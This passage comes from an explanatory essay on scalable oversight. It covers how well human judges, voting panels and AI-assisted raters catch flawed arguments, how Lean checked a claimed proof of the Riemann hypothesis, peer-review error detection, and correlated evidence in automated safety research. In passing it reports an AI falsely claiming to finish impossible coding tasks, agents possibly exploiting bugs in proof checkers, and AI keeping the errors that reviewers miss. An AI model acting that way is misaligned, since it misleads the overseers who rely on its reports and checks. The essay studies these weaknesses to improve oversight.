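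A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students. After the training, they moved between lines more often, as mathematicians do. In a third experiment, with 107 students in ordinary calculus lectures, the gain was 0.41 standard deviations, and it was still 0.35 when students read a different proof 20 days later. This effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment. Part of the difference may be because students in the first experiment explained the proof aloud just before the test, with instructions to use their training.

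All the proofs were valid, and the tests measured how well students understood them, not whether they could tell a valid proof from a flawed one. Better understanding would probably help students spot flaws too, but a reader who has learned to find a reason for every line might also invent one for an unjustified line.

Hodds and colleagues think their results fit the view that students miss logical errors because they read carelessly, not because they can't reason about proofs. They cite Weber's finding that students rarely spent more than two minutes evaluating an argument. For the first experiment, however, they deliberately chose a proof that needed only mathematics the students already knew. The training got students to produce small pieces of argument they were capable of producing, but it can't supply a theorem the reader has never seen.

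Giving readers ready-made explanations seems to work less well. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, tested e-Proofs, which highlight parts of a proof on screen while a recorded lecturer explains them. Students who had used e-Proofs in a course liked them. The experiment compared 21 students who studied an e-Proof with 28 who studied the same proof on paper. The groups did about equally well immediately afterwards, but two weeks later the e-Proof group's score had dropped by 2.8 points out of 18, compared with 1.3 for the paper group. Eye tracking in a second study suggested that students with an e-Proof put in less effort whenever the recording wasn't playing. This is only indirect evidence about judging, since someone judging a debate doesn't need to remember it two weeks later. Still, if an AI explains every step, the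 judge may do less of the thinking that would reveal a bad step.

Direct teaching can supply a missing skill when there is a method to teach, as Kruger and Dunning's booklet did for the card task. Few research-level arguments can be checked by such a method. Irving and Askell also suggested training judges in argument mapping, which means diagramming how an argument's reasons support its conclusion. They had no data on whether this helps people judge debates.

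### Finding superjudges

Developers could also look for people who already judge well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* modelled its "superjudges" on superforecasters, the amateurs in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project who beat many professionals at predicting world events. The superforecasters owed their lead partly to methods others could learn, and they did even better in teams. Even brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results one to two years later.

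Nobody seems to have published a comparable test with judges of AI debates. Such a test would have to pick the best judges on one set of debates and try them on another, because some high scorers will just have been lucky. If the first test were about as reliable as the Argument Judgement Test (0.55), people who scored 2 standard deviations above average would score only about 1.1 above on average the next time. The judges would also have to face debaters who had learned their particular weaknesses, a problem forecasters don't have.

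Unlike forecasters, who eventually find out whether they were right, judges may never find out on the questions that matter most for oversight. It would therefore be hard to select them for accuracy on those questions or to teach them from their mistakes. Irving and Askell mention filters that don't require knowing the right answer, such as checking a judge's verdicts against those of other judges, but that filter would exclude a judge who was the only one to notice a mistake.

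Some evidence suggests that judges improve with practice. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, although some of the gain may have come from less accurate raters dropping out. These raters could look up the facts they needed. A search for superjudges might find people who are more skilled than average, but it would not find anyone able to judge an argument that is beyond every human.

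### Giving each judge one step

If a whole argument is too much for one judge, each step could go to a different person, a method called factored evaluation. The research organization Ought (2020) tried it on claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews.

An "expert", meaning someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step. They estimated either how likely the main claim was if all the smaller claims were true, or how likely a smaller claim was given the quotations. An argument passed only if every step passed.

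Ought also showed judges simpler versions, with either the claim alone or the claim and some quotations but no smaller claims. The analysis used 2,722 judgments, and at least four people judged each step.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
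| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The two lower rows are better than that, but Ought chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the data. In the last row, an argument failed if any judge gave any of its steps less than about a 23% chance. A more ordinary rule required the lower quartile of judgments on each step to be above 50%. Under that rule, the full arguments for 9 of the 25 false claims passed and those for 12 of the 24 true claims failed, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4. The experiment also did not establish that splitting the argument was any better than showing one person the claim and some quotations.

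The method caught false claims best when one step looked weak on its own. Nine of the false claims, but only one of the true claims, rested on a step that at least a quarter of its judges rated below about 25%.

Ought's method mostly missed arguments that lacked a necessary piece of evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It was supported by two smaller claims, that the reviewer emphasized the film's political statements and that the reviewer was excited the film was spreading despite the ban. Judges accepted the argument, although nothing in it showed that the reviewer wanted people to see the film for its politics rather than its artistic treatment of history, which was the real reason. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation can't show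 that evidence is missing. Ought found that overlooked gaps like this contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed, and that overly complex steps also contributed to eight.

Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered across the review and wouldn't fit into a short quotation. True claims could fail for the same reason, for example when a reviewer's description suggested over a whole paragraph that a film was good without saying so. Mistakes by the people who built the arguments also contributed to 8 of the 12 cases in which a true claim failed.

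Ought's staff wrote the claims, chose ones that suited the method, and knew the purpose of the experiment. Judges lacked only the review, which they could easily have understood, so this was a gap in information. In principle, splitting an argument among judges means that none of them has to understand all of it. But someone still has to construct the argument, and each judge has to notice when her step is unjustified. These judges overlooked missing steps, as students did when reading proofs. A plain-language rebuttal, which Ought recommends for future experiments, might have exposed the gap in the China argument.

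In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, broke each question into parts, answered them, and asked people for help with any part on which its confidence was below 80%. It then combined the results into a final answer. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this method was more accurate than unaided people by 25 percentage points for questions about long passages, 18 for very hard exam questions and 10 for factual questions. Each figure is based on about 30 questions at most, and part of the gain may come from the AI's own answers. There was no gain on three sets of questions about spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the AI had split up what a conversation was about, which didn't help people decide whether someone in it was lying.

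### Majority votes

A vote among several judges can be much more accurate than any one of them. The Condorcet jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, describes when this happens. If 11 judges each have a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The same formula with 51 or more out of 101 gives the last column.

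| Each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

So a vote makes fairly good judges better and fairly bad ones worse.

The theorem also fails if judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where a tempting error misleads most people. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, but their errors are not independent. When one judge is wrong, the question is probably one of the misleading ones, so the chance that the next judge is also wrong rises from 40% to about 63%. A majority vote of 11 judges is almost always right on the first half of the questions but right only 8% of the time on the second. Overall it is right 54% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

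Majority votes fall well short of the accuracy they would reach if people's errors were independent. In Jain and colleagues' first round, an average of 5.5 people rated each sentence, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 90%. In Xu and colleagues' study, majority votes of three people raised overall accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9%, but did not help on questions about sabotage by AI agents, where individuals scored 43.8% and the majority 42.2%.

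A majority vote removes careless mistakes, since different people make them at different times, but it can't make up for knowledge that most of the judges lack. If only one judge sees a flaw in the argument, she is outvoted. In a discussion she can explain the flaw, as people did with the reasoning puzzles, but this helps only if the others can follow her. In Carro and colleagues' trial, discussion did not improve the judging.

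### Weighting judges by confidence

Weighting votes by confidence could stop weaker judges from outvoting a better one. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors, a simple majority is right 79% of the time. The best rule gives a judge with accuracy p a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for the first judge and 0.4 for each of the others. The first judge's vote then always decides the verdict, which is right 90% of the time. But if a weaker judge sounds the most certain and gets the weight of 2.2 instead, accuracy falls to 60%.

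Weighting judges by confidence therefore helps when the most confident judges are also the most accurate. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy after Carro and colleagues' debates, but not in Kaufman and colleagues' study of programmers. Weighting can make better use of a skilled judge if the panel has one, but it also gives more weight to a wrong answer that seems obviously right to everyone.

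### AI assistants for raters

An AI assistant might make up for a skill the judge lacks by doing part of the checking, but the judge may then adopt its mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, the best kind of help was to show raters only the AI's search results and selected passages. On sentences where the AI was unsure but right, this raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised it to 86%, but made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. Passages supply missing facts, so they can help a judge who lacks information, but they wouldn't do much for one who couldn't understand them.

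Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the AI's least confident questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had got right, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

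Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was lying and whether its plan of action was safe. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with no indication of the model's confidence. Others worked through questions that Google's Gemini had split into parts. The table shows how often the majority of three raters was right.

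| | Unaided | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's candidate answers: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's subtasks: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. They also recognized dangerous plans as unsafe less often, 81.2% of the time with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, down from 89.7%. Offering alternatives didn't stop people from missing the AI's mistakes. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. Splitting questions into parts often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

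Shi and colleagues didn't assign raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups might explain some of the drop in corrections. But the drop is large and appeared with both kinds of help. It also matters more for oversight than average accuracy does, because a human check is useful only if it catches the AI's errors.

### Combining people's answers with an AI's

People and AI can also answer separately, with a rule deciding whose answer to use. This keeps the person's judgment independent. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided raters and Sonnet were about equally accurate but often failed on different questions. A rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60),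 so a person added more to the panel than a second AI did.

No real rule came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Xu and colleagues found a gain of only 0.4 points, partly because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions. The AI was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker did better because its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

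A rule for combining people's answers with an AI's helps only if people are already right about some things the AI gets wrong, and if some signal shows which things those are. It doesn't make anyone a better judge. On 22% of Shi and colleagues' questions, the unaided raters and Sonnet were both wrong, so no rule for choosing between them could have found the right answer. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without verdicts, or asking for their own answer before they see the AI's, and testing both methods on questions where the AI is confidently wrong.

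## How people now check AI mathematics, code and research

All these methods for helping weak judges still need someone to follow at least part of the argument. In mathematics, people can now leave that work to a program that checks every step. In November 2026, people used such programs to check a proof of one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and accepted it within a day, before anyone had written a full explanation of it. Most research has no such program, so people have to rely on their own judgment.

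### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. It implies that the number of primes below any large number stays close to what a standard formula predicts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the announcement came with a four-page note and computer code, but no paper. The code had about 17 million lines, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

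Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of checked mathematics, has nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

In Lean, a statement describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that kind. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel determines what kind of object the proof is and compares it with the statement. In Inglis and Alcock's study, 11 of the 18 students accepted a tidy argument that proved the converse of the theorem. The kernel would reject that argument because its procedure turns proofs of B into proofs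 of A.

The kernel also rejects any unjustified step, so the author can't leave gaps for the reader to fill. Each step must be justified either directly or by citing a theorem that Lean has already checked. Fluent writing and the author's reputation don't affect the result.

Checking is also fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports tests in which an independent checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The person who runs the checker doesn't need to understand the proof. Complexity theory describes this gap between finding a proof and checking it.

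### What people still had to check

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the announcement, set out four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them as follows:

| Question | What people did for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what it should? | Used the version in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted |
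| Does the code compile (build without errors)? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Compared the two statements with two independent programs |
| Is the proof valid? | Ran Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |

Only the first question takes mathematical judgment, and it can be harder than it looks. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The Lean version looks right but is false, because its variables are natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

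That mistake would do little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Any claim that all primes smaller than 2 have some property is true, because there are no such primes. A checker would accept a proof of it, so people have to notice that the claim is useless.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case because people didn't have to trust a formal statement written by the AI that proved it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year and a half before the proof appeared.

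Other statements are much harder to check. At the time of Xena's post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom had used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The file with Axiom's statement drew on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contained the relevant definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

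According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable if most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false, but a proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

People may also think a proof shows more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily think Lean had confirmed the main result.

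### Axioms and faulty checkers

A Lean proof can also rest on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. An author could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom, so people use Lean to list every axiom a theorem depends on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms, as did Sutherland. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection, and the third is used when grouping equivalent objects together.

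The checker may have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, partly because AI had become good at finding them. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Still, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement.

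Running these checks takes more computing power than most people have. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rubinstein and Sutherland checked the Riemann hypothesis proof on university computers, but both used Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, whose AI had found the proof. Relying on that tool would be a serious weakness if theirs were the only checks, but many people ran the checks separately, with programs by different authors, so a single faulty tool is unlikely to have misled them all.

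### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

The checkers confirmed that the theorem is true but did not explain the proof. Rubinstein began writing an explanation with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November, the draft was 265 pages long and reduced the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler hypotheses, none of which it fully proved. Some of the material it relied on came from the Lean code.

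On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. All six checkers that Rubinstein ran accepted it. Sernau's group also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines, which is still far longer than anything a mathematician would normally read.

So people can be almost certain that the proof is correct without judging its argument, because they only need to judge a short statement and the reliability of some programs. That is enough for a yes-or-no verdict, but it doesn't make them better at judging the next argument if it comes without a formal proof.

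A mathematician who uses Lean on her own work is in a different position because she already understands the argument and can use Lean to catch slips. For example, Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI to translate papers into Lean and check them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into checkable form but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

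### Proving the right thing about software

Formal proofs can also show that a program has a certain property. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. This kind of work used to take people years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

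A proof might show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program gives correct answers. Someone has to decide whether these limits matter for how people will use the program.

Choosing the right property to prove can be difficult even for a simple program. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A function that always returns an empty list has this property. The programmer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

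People can easily overlook this requirement because nothing on the page is wrong. Students had the same trouble with the proof by induction that left out its first part. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, programmers judged properties stated in a single line of code and missed about half of the incorrect ones. With a proof checker, people don't have to read a long argument, but if they can't reliably judge a one-line assertion, they may also approve the wrong property.

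### How many errors skilled reviewers find

Most research makes claims that nobody can yet state in Lean, such as that a drug works or that a safety test measures what it is supposed to. The usual check is peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it. Researchers have measured how well this works by deliberately adding errors to papers.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. 221 people reviewed it. A typical reviewer pointed out two of the weaknesses, and 16% pointed out none.

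*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger study of 607 reviewers for the same journal. Each of the three papers had nine major errors, and reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers were trained after the first paper, but the training made little difference.

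These rates of 25 to 33% are close to the 34% for the single clinician who looked for errors in medical solutions in *FindTheFlaws*. Peer reviewers usually do similar research themselves, so lack of research skill can't be the main reason they miss so much. They may not have enough time, or they may stop listing problems once they have decided to reject a paper.

Using more reviewers helps, but less than it would if they found errors independently. In that case, if each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding any given error, two would find 50% of the errors and three would find 64%. But a second reviewer is likely to find many of the same errors as the first, because some errors are much easier to find than others. In Schroter and colleagues' study, reviewers most often noticed that patients had been assigned to treatments in a biased way.

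The researchers also chose these errors without first testing them on reviewers. Training an AI on reviewers' approval would in effect test its errors on reviewers, and the AI would tend to keep the ones they miss.

### Judging plans for safety research

People sometimes have to judge proposed research before there are any results to examine. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. There was no answer key, so they used the preferences of ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience.

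Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, three for each. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see how reliable the preferences were, Baig and colleagues counted how often a researcher in one pair agreed with those in the other pair about which of two proposals was better:

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
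|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasize the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which came from combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Without the filter, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion involved strong confidence. On the rest, the researchers making the comparisons agreed with each other no more often than they would have by chance.

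Recordings of the discussions suggest several reasons for this. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More often, they disagreed about what would work (23%) or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility (21%). The last of these may not be an error. A reader who commented on *TASTE* also calculated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

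For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. The two proposals in a pair could be written for different questions, but there was a limit on how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen label 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gave 83%, but it covered only the 50 pairs in which the same second researcher had scored both proposals.

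The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The other models did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18. Models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, were told not to focus on this.

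So a model could do very well on other tasks and still be unable to predict which research plans these people would prefer. That may mean the models are poor judges of research. But the labels are preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. If two researchers each picked the better proposal with probability p, and their errors were independent, they would agree with probability

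p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% would then mean that each was right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief about which techniques work, they will agree and still be wrong, and a model that judged the techniques correctly would get a low score.

### Tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* starts from this lack of an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, are still easy to judge. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because a developer who trains an AI on those judgments will train it to make the same mistakes.

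They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. At each stage, someone has to estimate how likely it is that the new AI secretly pursues goals of its own. Releasing the AI to see what it does would be too dangerous, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows about the new system.

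Reviewers also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the odds that a new AI is safe start out even, and each of ten studies doubles them. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the AI is unsafe is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and therefore provide no evidence of safety. The chance that the AI is unsafe is then about 5%, or 50 times higher. A reviewer could check every study, find no mistakes, and still badly underestimate the danger.

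Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI does the research, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. AI can also produce more studies than people have time to read. The problem can arise even when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of cases. People can catch false reports like that by running the code, but they have no such test for a mistaken judgment about what ten studies together show.

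One could reply that scientists have always relied on fallible judgment and have corrected their mistakes over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, but later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works where people can safely test ideas and try again, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake. This part of their argument depends most on how AI develops, because people will have some chance to learn from their errors if weaker systems fail in similar but less harmful ways first.

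Another reply is that AI trained on tasks with clear answers will also get better at tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues call this one of the two leading approaches, but point out that confirming it has worked requires being able to judge work on the tasks without clear answers. They attribute models' skill at writing, which also lacks clear answers, to people being able to judge writing reliably enough for training. The *TASTE* results also count somewhat against this reply, because some of the models that did best on general tests of AI agents chose between research proposals no better than chance.

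Scalable oversight, the other leading approach, could use debate to divide a hard judgment into easier ones. Experts may still disagree on some of those, such as how much an experiment on a small model shows about a large one. Bowkis and colleagues say that dividing the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that how often this is true remains an open question. They also argue that no existing method satisfactorily combines the answers when the evidence is correlated.

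*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes closest to an experimental reply. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. This shows AI can do useful safety research when a test can measure success. The paper warns, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that the result may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

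Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test of their argument. One team would have an AI hide errors in research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. This would resemble the studies of peer review, except that an AI would choose the errors and could learn which ones reviewers miss.
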